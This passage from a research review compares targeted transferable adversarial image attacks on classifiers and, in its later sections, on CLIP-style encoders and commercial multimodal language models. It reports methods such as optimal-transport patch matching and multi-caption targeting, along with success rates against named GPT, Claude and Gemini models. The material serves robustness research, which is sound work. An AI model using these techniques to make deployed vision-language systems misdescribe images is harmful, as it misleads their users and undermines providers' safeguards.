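A strong link between two classes did not guarantee that the attack would succeed. The victim models often classified boats as large vehicles, but pushing an image towards "boat" hardly ever made them classify it as a large vehicle. A whole photograph of a boat may contain water, a horizon or a large flat hull, and the perturbation may not reproduce whichever of these the victim was using. Success also depended on the original image. When the attack pushed images towards "lizard" to get them classified as "snake", it succeeded on 84% of monkeys but only 32% of clothing.

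Inkawhich and colleagues expected the output loss to do badly because the surrogate's exact boundaries are irrelevant to a victim model with different classes. A second experiment suggests that this explains only part of the failure. They used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack place classifiers on 20 pairs of classes, eight of which had matching labels, such as "fountain" in both. Even for these eight, the output loss averaged only 3.1%, compared with 43.7% for the feature loss. For the other 12, the averages were 2.3% and 26.4%.

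The comparison uses the same surrogates, solver, budget and images for both losses, which makes it one of the cleaner tests of the two, but the setup still favours the feature loss. Ten steps of cross-entropy make a weak boundary attack, and Inkawhich and colleagues did not try the logit loss or a longer run. The feature attack also used auxiliary networks trained on labelled images, and layers chosen for how well they transferred between the two surrogates. The researchers picked the pairs from the strongest links, so the averages do not describe an arbitrary target. The feature loss also includes the disruption term, so the test does not isolate the effect of modelling the class.

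### Fragile features and visible resemblance

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports another explanation of transfer, which is that classifiers relying on the same non-robust features will fail on the same adversarial examples. A classifier can use any pattern that predicts the label, including non-robust features, which are so faint that a tiny change reverses them. The two central pixels in Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits are an extreme case of a fragile feature that two models did not share.

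Perturbations that make another model predict a chosen class often look like that class. Shared fragile patterns don't fully explain this, because they wouldn't require any resemblance. For example, when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogate towards the data distribution, a perturbed image of a frog took on the texture of corn. The resemblance is easiest to see when the perturbation budget is large or unlimited, as in their pictures, so it is weaker evidence about attacks at 16/255.

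The perturbations that two ordinary surrogates produced for the same image had a correlation of about zero, much like the gradients that Liu and colleagues measured. After fine-tuning, the perturbations were clearly more alike. With VGG19 as the surrogate and the same kind of solver, targeted success on ResNet-50 rose from 0.3% to 84.5%. VGG19's architecture therefore doesn't inevitably make it a poor surrogate.

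Slightly robust networks allow a more direct test of which features an attack uses. Zhu and colleagues attacked versions of ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples with very small changes, of length 0.05 or 0.1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. By comparison, changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 16 levels gives a length of about 24. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks crafted using an ordinary or fine-tuned ResNet-50.

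| Attack | Ordinary VGG19 | ResNet-50 trained at 0.05 | ResNet-50 trained at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' per-image attack | 70.8% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| TTP generator | 81.1% | 75.0% | 7.6% |
| Fine-tuned surrogate | 87.8% | 94.9% | 59.4% |

The per-image attack transferred well to a different architecture but almost never to a slightly robust model with the surrogate's own architecture. Much of its success on ordinary models therefore seems to depend on fragile features that even light adversarial training removes. Sharing these features can be enough for a perturbation to transfer between two ordinary models. The fine-tuned surrogate produced perturbations that depend on sturdier features, closer to the target class itself, so they also transfer to models that have stopped using the fragile ones.

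This suggests that a slightly robust network should also make a good surrogate, because attacks that follow its gradient no longer target the most fragile patterns. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning works similarly, since part of its penalty makes the surrogate less sensitive to small changes. The fine-tuning also lowers the surrogate's accuracy, so better classification does not explain the gain in transfer. Heavy adversarial training might help less, because the surrogate could stop using features that ordinary victim models still use.

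The 2026 boundary measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* are consistent with this reasoning. The distance to the boundary varied less across directions in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. An attack that used the adversarially trained network as its surrogate would find fewer unusually short paths to the boundary that exist only in that network. This link to transfer is an inference, because the study measured boundaries within individual networks.

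## Measured comparisons of the three families

If models agree more about what a class looks like than about where its boundary lies, feature and distribution objectives should beat boundary objectives in direct tests. In the scores published in 2021, they did so by a wide margin. Running the boundary attacks for longer removed most of that margin in later tests, and the best recent targeted scores come from boundary losses combined with better image transformations or better surrogates.

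### The scores of 2021

Naseer and colleagues compared TTP, their generator trained to match a target class, with earlier attacks. They used ten target classes and pushed almost 50,000 ImageNet validation images towards each one, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the table of targeted success rates, the first three attacks optimise each image separately and the last three use a trained generator, but only TTP has a distribution objective.

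| Attack | On ResNet-50, the surrogate | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | VGG-19 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 93.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 99.0% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Poincaré-triplet loss | 99.2% | 12.0% | 3.2% |
| GAP | 96.8% | 58.5% | 15.8% |
| CDA | 96.3% | 64.6% | 16.2% |
| TTP | 97.0% | 78.2% | 45.9% |

The attack with the highest score on the surrogate, the Poincaré-triplet loss, reached the target on VGG-19 only 12.0% of the time.

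A smaller test added attacks on internal features. It used the same ten classes, and the 450 source images for each target class came from the other nine.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-19 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Feature Distribution Attack, one layer | 21.0% | 34.0% | 2.1% |
| Feature Distribution Attack, several layers | 48.3% | 48.3% | 5.4% |
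| CDA | 75.7% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| TTP | 84.4% | 69.6% | 47.1% |

With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack came within about five points of CDA, although it has no generator.

Ten classes is a narrow test, and when Naseer and colleagues used 100 target classes, TTP's transfer success from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 fell to 69.6% and CDA's to 53.4%. TTP's lead over CDA grew slightly.

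### How much of the gap comes with the generator

CDA trains its generator with a boundary loss. On VGG-19, the best per-image attack, which uses the Poincaré-triplet loss, scores 12.0% and CDA scores 64.6%, so this gain comes with the trained generator and not with a new kind of objective. The gain is 52.6 of the 66.2 points between the Poincaré-triplet loss and TTP. The distribution objective can account for at most the remaining 13.6 points.

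The surrogate affects how much of the gain comes from the generator and how much from switching from CDA to TTP. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the generator adds 13.0 points and the switch adds 29.7. TTP's approach seems to help most when the surrogate is poor.

Even the 13.6 points are an upper limit on the objective's effect, since TTP also adds smoothing and altered copies of the source images. Comparing GAP with CDA gives a sense of how much such details matter. Both use cross-entropy for the target class and the same generator architecture as TTP, yet CDA scored 6.1 points higher than GAP on VGG-19.

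In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the loss from that of the generator. They used the same three boundary losses to train a fixed pattern added to every image and a generator that adapts the pattern to each image. The perturbation budget was 10 brightness levels, and there were eight target classes. The table gives targeted success on the surrogate, ResNet-50, then the average over DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18.

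| Loss | Fixed pattern: surrogate / other models | Generator: surrogate / other models |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.2% / 8.6% | 54.7% / 12.7% |
| CDA's targeted loss | 73.7% / 7.9% | 58.9% / 14.5% |
| Margin | 77.0% / 11.8% | 73.2% / 21.5% |

With every loss, the generator did worse than the fixed pattern on the surrogate but better on the other models, where it added between 4.2 and 9.7 points. The choice of loss mattered about as much, as replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss added 8.8 points to the generator's transfer.

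The first two rows also show roughly how much results vary by chance. CDA's extra term cannot affect training, so the two losses should give equal results, but they differ by up to 1.8 points on the other models and 4.2 on the surrogate. A gap of one or two points between generators is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

This comparison also has limits. It uses a fixed pattern, which is a weaker attack than one optimised for each image, and Weng and colleagues did not include a distribution loss. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, no combination averaged more than 2% on the other models.

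### The reply from a plain boundary attack

Naseer and colleagues ran the per-image attacks with their default settings, which stop after few steps. Zhao and colleagues repeated the ten-class comparison on the 1,000 contest images with the logit loss, random resizing and 300 steps. They used either ResNet-50 or four ResNets of different depths as surrogates, and used the same models to train TTP's generators.

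| Budget and attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Four ResNets to DenseNet-121 | Four ResNets to VGG-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| 16/255, logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 86.4% |
| 8/255, TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 53.4% |
| 8/255, logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 67.7% |

At the usual budget, TTP beat the logit attack by about five points with one surrogate but lost by about seven points with four, so their averages are nearly equal.

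For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the best per-image attack in the 2021 comparison scored 62 points below TTP, while the logit attack, tested in a separate study, scored less than four points below it. The two studies used different test images, but TTP's score was nearly the same in both. A per-image attack with a better loss and more steps could therefore achieve most of the gain that had seemed to come from training a generator.

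Zhao and colleagues also compared boundary losses with the four-layer Feature Distribution Attack, including its output loss. The original code was not public, so they used the only test they could reproduce, which starts from random noise and sets no perturbation limit. Each result is an average over 4,000 images with random targets. In their preprint, every attack ran for 200 steps.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 |
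|---|---|---|
| Feature Distribution Attack, four layers and output loss | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Poincaré-triplet loss | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit loss | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Even cross-entropy did slightly better than the feature attack. But the boundary attacks used random resizing and gradient smoothing, which the Feature Distribution Attack's usual solver doesn't include. With no limit on the size of the change, the attacks also avoided the difficulty most attackers face of fitting the target's features into a small change. The result weakens the claim that hidden-layer class models are necessary for transfer, but it doesn't settle which objective is better at 16/255.

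### Settings that change the order

Stopping an attack early can reverse the ranking of losses, even among boundary losses. Zhao and colleagues attacked six models in turn, using the rest as surrogates. After 20 steps, the Poincaré-triplet loss averaged 56.8% success and cross-entropy 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4%. The Activation Attack and the original Feature Distribution Attack ran for ten steps, and none of these comparisons includes their success after 300 steps within a budget. A longer run may help them as much as it helped the logit attack.

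**Similarity between models.** In that six-model test, each victim had a closely related surrogate, and the losses scored within four points of one another. When Zhao and colleagues removed all architectural overlap, the logit loss performed much better than the others. TTP also depends on similarity. Naseer and colleagues found that it transferred better from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is the weaker model. A study that tests mainly on models similar to its surrogate will understate the differences between attacks.

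**The surrogate's training.** *Everywhere Attack* supports earlier evidence suggesting that a slightly robust network makes a good surrogate, at least for distant victims. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one lightly trained on adversarial examples raised the logit attack's success on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%, but lowered it on VGG-16 from 61.9% to 55.9%. The better surrogate therefore depends on the victim, even when the loss is the same.

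The logit attack took the lead over TTP in Zhao and colleagues' test when they halved the perturbation budget to 8/255. They suggest that TTP relies on recognisable patterns of the target class, which need a larger budget to appear. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* found a similar change with boundary attacks fine-tuned on internal features. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten targets, TTP averaged 64.9% at 16/255 and the best fine-tuned attack averaged 60.9%. At 8/255, TTP averaged 29.5% and the best fine-tuned attack 33.0%. On Inception-v3, however, TTP led at both budgets.

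The distribution objective may not be the cause of this weakness, because C-GSP, a multi-class generator trained with cross-entropy, also fell, from 51.5% to 6.3%. A per-image attack optimises afresh for each budget, whereas the study apparently used the same ten downloaded TTP generators for both budgets. Part of the drop may come from using a generator at a budget it was not trained for.

**Target class.** Cross-entropy beats the logit loss when the target is the original image's second-ranked class, but it is already behind for the tenth-ranked class, at 76.7% against 81.3%. Testing only the easiest targets would therefore have made cross-entropy look better.

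*Everywhere Attack* repeated the test with the least likely class as the target. From ResNet-50, the plain logit attack's average success rate over four victim models fell from 38.6% with random targets to 25.8%. TTP is missing from this test because it would need a generator for each of 1,000 classes on each of four surrogates. Zhao and colleagues and both later studies compared TTP with per-image attacks on the ten classes in Naseer and colleagues' main test, so their results provide little evidence of how TTP performs on the hardest targets.

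### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Everywhere Attack*, published in January 2025, added a transformer, Swin, to the victim models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others, whereas ResNets and VGGs apply the same small filters across the image. All the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16 levels, and the per-image attacks ran for 200 steps.

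| Attack | Average | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean feature mixup, with local attacks | 75.5% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| TTP | 59.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Logit, with local attacks | 53.9% | 83.1% | 74.0% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| C-GSP | 47.3% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 30.1% | 34.4% |

The "local attacks" on small regions of the image are the paper's own addition. Clean feature mixup blends features from other, unaltered images into the surrogate's layers while the attack runs, so the attack has to overcome this interference to reach the target. Despite its name, clean feature mixup isn't a feature-point objective, because it doesn't match those features.

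TTP beat the logit attack on Inception-v3 and Swin, the two victims least like ResNet-50, but lost to it on DenseNet-121. Clean feature mixup beat both on every victim. However, the methods used different amounts of computation. Each step with local attacks passes ten images through the surrogate, so 200 steps required about 2,000 passes per adversarial example.

*Everywhere Attack* also tested Google Cloud Vision, using a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The target label appeared for 6 of 100 images with the plain logit attack, 26 with clean feature mixup, and 47 with clean feature mixup and local attacks together. The paper did not test a generator on this service.

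Wang and colleagues included four transformers in their 2026 benchmark: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The table gives targeted success on the surrogate, ResNet-50, and average targeted success, calculated from their results, on three convolutional victims (VGG-16, MobileNetv2 and Inception-v3) and on the four transformers. It leaves out defended models.

| Attack | Kind | Surrogate | Convolutional victims | Transformers |
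|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Boundary, per image | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | Per image, finished on internal features | 97.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Clean feature mixup | Per image, mixed features | 99.1% | 54.7% | 42.4% |
| Everywhere | Per image, local and whole | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| L2T | Per image, varied transformations | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| AIM | Generator, given a target picture | 69.4% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
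| TTP | Generator, class distribution | 71.1% | 52.3% | 24.7% |
| M3D | Generator, boundary loss | 88.5% | 76.0% | 51.3% |

L2T has the highest averages on both groups of victims, although it was designed for untargeted attacks. It apparently uses the benchmark's default loss, cross-entropy, so the most successful attack in the table has one of the simplest objectives. Among the generators, M3D, which uses a boundary loss and trains its surrogates to differ in their predictions, beats TTP on all of these victims.

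Transformers are harder to fool for all eight attacks, but they differ greatly from one another. Every attack did worst on ViT and best on Visformer, which combines attention with convolutional layers. TTP reached the target for 47.8% of images on Visformer and 8.0% on ViT, while L2T's rates were 93.6% and 41.5%.

The low figure for the logit attack should be interpreted cautiously. The attack trailed TTP by 49 points on VGG-16, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who used random resizing, found a gap of about six. TTP did no better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which suggests that its generators were trained against an older set of ResNet-50 weights. Comparisons between generators and per-image attacks in this table are therefore rough.

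Wang and colleagues conclude that manipulating intermediate features consistently beats manipulating logits. Their results support this for clean feature mixup but not for feature-space fine-tuning, which did worse than the logit attack on both groups of victim models.

Feature objectives are still used, now often as a finishing stage for boundary attacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compared 200 steps of the logit attack with 160 steps followed by ten that strengthen features linked to the target class. With examples crafted on ResNet-50, the second version raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 70.0% to 75.3% and on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 15.8%. Averaging the intermediate images, the paper's own contribution, raised these figures to 78.6% and 18.7%.

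Boundary losses lead current results for targeted transfer, mainly because of the techniques researchers have added to them. TTP remains competitive against convolutional victim models. The targeted part of the 2026 benchmark doesn't include the Activation Attack or the Feature Distribution Attack, so the evidence for how they compare comes from older ten-step tests.

### Comparisons that isolate the objective

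The cleanest comparisons are within one family. Zhao and colleagues changed only the loss when they tested cross-entropy, the Poincaré-triplet loss and the logit loss. The comparison of boundary losses for universal perturbations also changed only the loss, but used a generator. Gao and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of the distance measure in feature-point attacks, but their target images changed along with it.

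Two tests come close to a controlled comparison across families. Inkawhich and colleagues compared an output loss with a feature loss on victims with different classes, but the feature loss benefited from extra labelled data. TTP's ablation kept the generator architecture fixed but used only one victim, a difficult one, and let other training details vary.

None of these studies tests all three families with the same surrogate, transformations, number of steps and opportunity for tuning. A fair test could run the logit loss, the distance to one target picture and the distance to a class mean for 300 steps each, with random resizing throughout. It would also need to report results at more than one budget and for low-ranked targets.

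### Trade-offs

The table describes typical versions of each attack. The transfer figures are for ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at 16/255. They come from tests with different images, targets and numbers of steps, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

| | Boundary: logit attack | Feature point: Activation Attack | Distribution: Feature Distribution Attack | Distribution: TTP generator |
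|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data | None | One picture, usually chosen from a small library | Many pictures of the class, plus pictures of other classes | About 1,300 pictures of the class, plus 50,000 source images |
| Labels | A surrogate that knows the class | None, beyond choosing the picture | "Target" or "other" for each training image | A set of pictures of one class; the surrogate can be unlabelled |
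| Training per class | None | None | One small network per layer | One generator, for 20 epochs |
| Time per image | About 3 seconds for 300 steps | Similar per step; published tests use ten steps | Similar per step; published tests use ten steps | One pass through the generator, a small fraction of a second |
| White-box success | Near 100% with a strong solver | 20% on ImageNet at a middle layer; at least 95% for feature matching near the output | Uneven, because the last layers can undo the resemblance | 97% on the model used in training |
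| Transfer | 73–76% after 300 steps | 2% after ten steps | 21% with one layer, 48% with several, after ten steps | 80–84% |
| Main failure mode | Fits the surrogate's own boundary, especially with a poor surrogate | Copies incidental details, or ends up in a third class | Depends on how well the surrogate's features separate the classes | Learns backgrounds shared by the target pictures; weakens at small budgets |

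## Attacks on image encoders and multimodal models

The attacks compared so far aim at one class from a fixed list, but many newer systems have no such list. A multimodal language model answers questions about a picture in free text, and an image search engine ranks pictures against whatever the user types. Such systems often process images with a general-purpose encoder, so an attacker who changes the encoder's output can affect all of them at once.

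### From classes to embeddings

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned pictures. Both output feature vectors, or embeddings, in a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. ImageBind uses a shared space for six kinds of input, including sound.

Zero-shot classification turns such an encoder into a classifier. The user chooses the classes, writes a prompt for each, such as "a photo of a snowmobile", and assigns the picture to the class whose prompt embedding is closest to the picture's. The user can reword the prompts at any time.

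Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write that most current multimodal language models use an encoder of this type. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each patch, and usually one more for the whole picture. A small network converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside words. The language model never receives the pixels, so it cannot check the picture to correct the encoder's errors.

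Each of the three objectives has a counterpart here.

A boundary objective can act on the output text. The attacker chooses a target sentence and minimizes the summed cross-entropy of its words, each conditioned on the image and the preceding words. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates approaching 100% for chosen captions on LLaVA, an open multimodal model, with its ordinary CLIP encoder. An adversarially trained encoder partly resisted attacks at small perturbation budgets, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. This loss requires gradients through the whole language model, which commercial providers do not release.

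A boundary objective can also apply to a similarity ranking. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, point out that zero-shot classification and retrieval only compare candidates, so the attack succeeds once the target's similarity exceeds every other candidate's, even if the target's similarity is low.

A feature-point objective raises the cosine similarity between the adversarial image's embedding and one target embedding, which may come from an image or a text. If the target is a class prompt, this is also a decision-boundary objective, the logit loss of the zero-shot classifier, because that classifier uses the prompt's embedding as the class weights.

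A distribution objective uses many target embeddings, such as those of fifty captions about elephants. In several recent attacks, "distribution" instead refers to the set of patches in one target picture.

### Why one target embedding is not enough

An attacker who wants a picture to appear in searches for elephants does not know whether a user will type "a photo of an elephant" or "a walking elephant". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* that an image aligned with one phrasing often fails on the others, and worked out when this happens.

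Let $z$ be the embedding of a random phrasing of the concept, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average over all phrasings. If the altered picture's embedding is $v$, also of length 1, its average cosine similarity to the phrasings is $v \cdot \mu$. Suppose the attack has nearly reached its single target $z_0$, so that $v \cdot z_0 \ge 1 - \eta$ for some small $\eta$. The distance between $v$ and $z_0$ is then at most $\sqrt{2\eta}$, and since $\mu$ is no longer than 1,

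$$v \cdot \mu \;\le\; z_0 \cdot \mu + \sqrt{2\eta}.$$

A near-perfect match with $z_0$ therefore carries over to the other phrasings only if $z_0$ is representative, meaning that it points in much the same direction as the average. If the attacker picks $z_0$ at random, the expected value of $z_0 \cdot \mu$ is

$$\|\mu\|^2 = 1 - V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the phrasings, or their average squared distance from $\mu$. The more varied the concept, the less a single target is worth.

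If a concept has two equally common phrasings whose embeddings are 60° apart, the average of the embeddings has length 0.87, so $V$ is 0.25. Matching one phrasing exactly gives a cosine of 1 with it and 0.5 with the other. The average is 0.75, which agrees with the formula. The direction midway between them has a cosine of 0.87 with both. If the phrasings are 90° apart, the average cosine is 0.5 for the single target and 0.71 for the midpoint.

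The analysis explains the pattern but does not predict success rates, because it is about average similarity, while a search attack has to rank first for each query.

An attacker could target the most representative phrasing instead of a random one, but this helps only a little. In a test with ImageBind on captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, an altered picture aimed at a random caption ranked first for 14.1% of unseen captions. Choosing the most central of 5,000 candidates raised this to 18.1%, and the chosen caption's cosine similarity with the estimated average was only 0.79. Zhang and colleagues explain that there may be no real caption in the average direction, so a better search cannot close the gap completely.

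### What several targets add

The method of Zhang and colleagues, called PTA, replaces the single target with $N$ examples of what a user might write. Without a defence to evade, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v \cdot z_j = v \cdot \bar z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $N$ targets. This is mean matching again, as in the two-number example. The objective does not reward the altered picture for reproducing the variety of the captions, which a single embedding could not do anyway.

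If the examples are representative, the expected squared error in $\bar z$ is $V/N$, so with a variance of 0.25, fifty examples reduce it to 0.005. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not reduce bias. If the attacker collects only captions that mention both elephants and forests, $\bar z$ will converge to the average for those captions instead of the intended one.

The number of targets made a large difference in a test with ImageBind on MSCOCO, where the altered picture had to rank first for captions that the attacker had not used:

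| Target captions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 33.1% |
| 10 | 50.5% |
| 20 | 67.3% |

This comparison is one of the more direct tests of a distribution objective against a feature-point objective, because the encoder, budget and solver stay the same. The captions also have to vary. When Zhang and colleagues kept fifty targets but reduced each caption to its keyword, the attack success rate fell from about 55% to about 1%.

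In the main white-box comparison, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using fifty captions as targets raised the success rate on MSCOCO from 20.3% to 71.3% for ImageBind, from 29.4% to 87.1% for LanguageBind and from 9.6% to 30.7% for One-PEACE. One-PEACE spreads its embeddings out more, which fits the role of variance in the analysis. Zero-shot classification left less room for improvement, because class prompts resemble one another more than captions do. Using several targets raised the average success rate on classification from 93.2% to 98.3% across three encoders and two datasets.

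The gains carried over to other encoders but were smaller. With each of four encoders as surrogate and the other three as victims, single-target attacks reached the chosen ImageNet class for 25% to 35% of images. Using several targets raised that rate by 0.5 to 13 percentage points.

Targets from another source also worked less well. When the captions came from Flickr30k and the test queries from MSCOCO, the success rate fell from 55.8% to 43.6% with several targets and from 14.1% to 4.4% with one.

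Whether a text or a picture makes the better target depends on the model under attack. Two earlier attacks that match an image made from the target text never ranked first in these retrieval tests, probably because CLIP-like encoders place images and texts in separate regions (the modality gap). An altered picture near a real elephant photograph competes with every other elephant photograph, while one near the text region is closer to the query than any real photograph. Attacks on multimodal language models favour picture targets. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that these transfer better than text targets.

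### Optimal transport on two patches

The embedding of a whole picture leaves out much of its detail. Attacks can also match the vectors for individual patches, but this requires pairing each patch of the altered picture with a patch of the target. Optimal transport finds the pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

Suppose each picture has two patches. Let the cost of a pair be one minus the cosine similarity of its vectors:

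| | Target patch A | Target patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered patch 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Altered patch 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both altered patches are closest to A. If each moved towards its nearest match, nothing in the altered picture would come to resemble B.

Optimal transport prevents this by giving every patch the same weight, here one half, and requiring that all of it be matched. Let $p$ be the weight that goes from patch 1 to A. The other half-weights then fix everything else: patch 1 sends $0.5 - p$ to B, and patch 2 sends $0.5 - p$ to A and $p$ to B. The total cost is

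$$0.2p + 0.4(0.5-p) + 0.3(0.5-p) + 0.9p = 0.35 + 0.4p.$$

The plan with the lowest cost, 0.35, has $p = 0$ and pairs patch 1 with B and patch 2 with A. The opposite pairing has a cost of 0.55. Uniform matching, which weights all pairs equally, has $p = 0.25$ and a cost of 0.45.

In practice the attacks use the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation that spreads the weight slightly. With their level of smoothing, $p$ is about 0.06, so roughly 12% of the weight goes to the higher-cost pairs. The attack then treats the plan as fixed, changes the picture to lower the cost of the chosen pairs, and computes a new plan at the next step.

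All the patches on the target side come from one picture. If it shows a dog on a beach, the transport plan also assigns weight to sand and sky. No step compares the picture with other dogs or estimates what dogs have in common. Optimal transport of this kind is therefore a richer feature-point objective that still depends on one picture. The KL loss in TTP, by contrast, compares the image with many photographs of a class, but it pairs them at random. Like the position-free distances of Gao and colleagues, optimal transport allows for differences in position, so a dog on the left can match a dog on the right.

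### Three attacks that match patches

FOA-Attack, from Jia, Gao and colleagues, adds the cosine distance between the two whole-image embeddings to a transport cost between patches. To reduce redundancy, it first groups each image's patches into a few clusters, then matches the cluster centres.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that cluster centres lose fine detail because they are averages. Their method, FRA-Attack, treats the patch vectors as a sequence and splits it into waves of different frequencies. The slowest wave is the sum over all patches, which the whole-picture embedding already largely covers. The attack keeps the strongest of the fast waves and matches those by optimal transport, so it matches patterns across the whole picture instead of patches. It also filters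 the fastest variations out of the pixel gradient, on the theory that these are specific to the surrogate.

The October 2026 attack of Jia, Qin and colleagues, IAU-FOA, again matches clusters but does not require all weight to be matched. A patch of background may have no counterpart in the target, and forcing a match could push the image towards a chance resemblance that exists only on the surrogate. IAU-FOA instead penalises unmatched weight, with a smaller penalty for clusters that have no close counterpart. It also averages the gradient over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, much as earlier attacks used random resizing.

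All three used a perturbation budget of 16/255, 300 steps and 1,000 pairs of source and target images. To score an attack, the researchers had the victim model describe the altered and target images, and a second language model rated how similar the descriptions were. A rating of about 0.5 or more counted as success. The table gives averages over the closed commercial models in each study's main test.

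| Attack | Surrogates | Victims | Success rate | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | Five GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2024–2025 | 46.7% | 36.2% |
| FRA-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | Six later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.9% | 53.3% |
| IAU-FOA | Three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | Six later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0% | 58.9% |

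Success rates vary widely between target models. FOA-Attack succeeded on 75.1% of pairs against GPT-4o but on 11.9% against Claude 3.5. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% across five models tested in August 2026, with rates ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Successful attacks also tend to make the model describe the target picture's general subject, but not all of its details. GPT-4o's descriptions of FOA-Attack's images matched at least one of three human-chosen keywords for the target picture 92% of the time, and all three 27% of the time.

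*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) comes closer to a distribution objective. Its method, M-Attack-V2, retrieves additional pictures related to the target to cover more of the target's meaning. It succeeded on 60% to 61% of pairs against the two models it found hardest to attack, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, although every transfer attack in the study was weak against both at a budget of only 4 levels. M-Attack-V2 is also the "best earlier attack" in FRA-Attack's row above, but Yuan and colleagues switched off its retrieval so that every method had one target picture. FRA-Attack's lead therefore does not show that one picture is better than several.

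### How much the patch matching contributes

Each attack combines patch matching with other changes, so the overall results do not isolate the effect of patch matching. Removing one component at a time is more informative.

The contribution of patch matching to FOA-Attack is doubtful. On 100 pairs, the full method succeeded against GPT-4o 81% of the time, compared with 76% without the patch term. But the full method starts with three clusters and tries again with five if the first attempt fails. With three clusters alone, it also succeeded 76% of the time. The extra five points may therefore come from the second attempt, and with only 100 pairs, they could be due to chance.

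FRA-Attack had an average success rate of 57.4% over three victim models, compared with 53.6% without its frequency-based matching. The choice of surrogates mattered far more: with a single CLIP encoder instead of three, the success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

IAU-FOA provides the strongest evidence for patch matching. On 100 pairs and six victim models, the full method averaged 85.5%. The average fell to 69.2% without the transport term and to 81.2% with ordinary balanced transport. Removing the brightness and colour changes lowered it to 67.5%, so they contributed about as much as the transport. Admix, an older augmentation method, recovered most of that loss, reaching 81.8%.

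Jia, Qin and colleagues also prove that transport can beat uniform matching on a victim the attacker cannot see. Suppose there are $K$ clusters in each picture, and that each altered cluster has one correct partner in the target. The proof assumes that:

- on the surrogate, the correct partner costs less than any other by at least a gap $\Delta$;
- on the victim, making a correct pair more similar helps by about $A$, while making a wrong pair more similar hurts by about $B$, with deviations of at most $\xi$.

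Transport then gives the better direction if

$$\frac{\tau \log K}{\Delta} + \frac{2\xi}{A+B} < 1 - \frac{1}{K},$$

where $\tau$ is the amount of smoothing. With the attack's own settings, $K = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and with no deviations at all, the gap $\Delta$ has to exceed about 0.26. That is a demanding condition on costs that are one minus a cosine.

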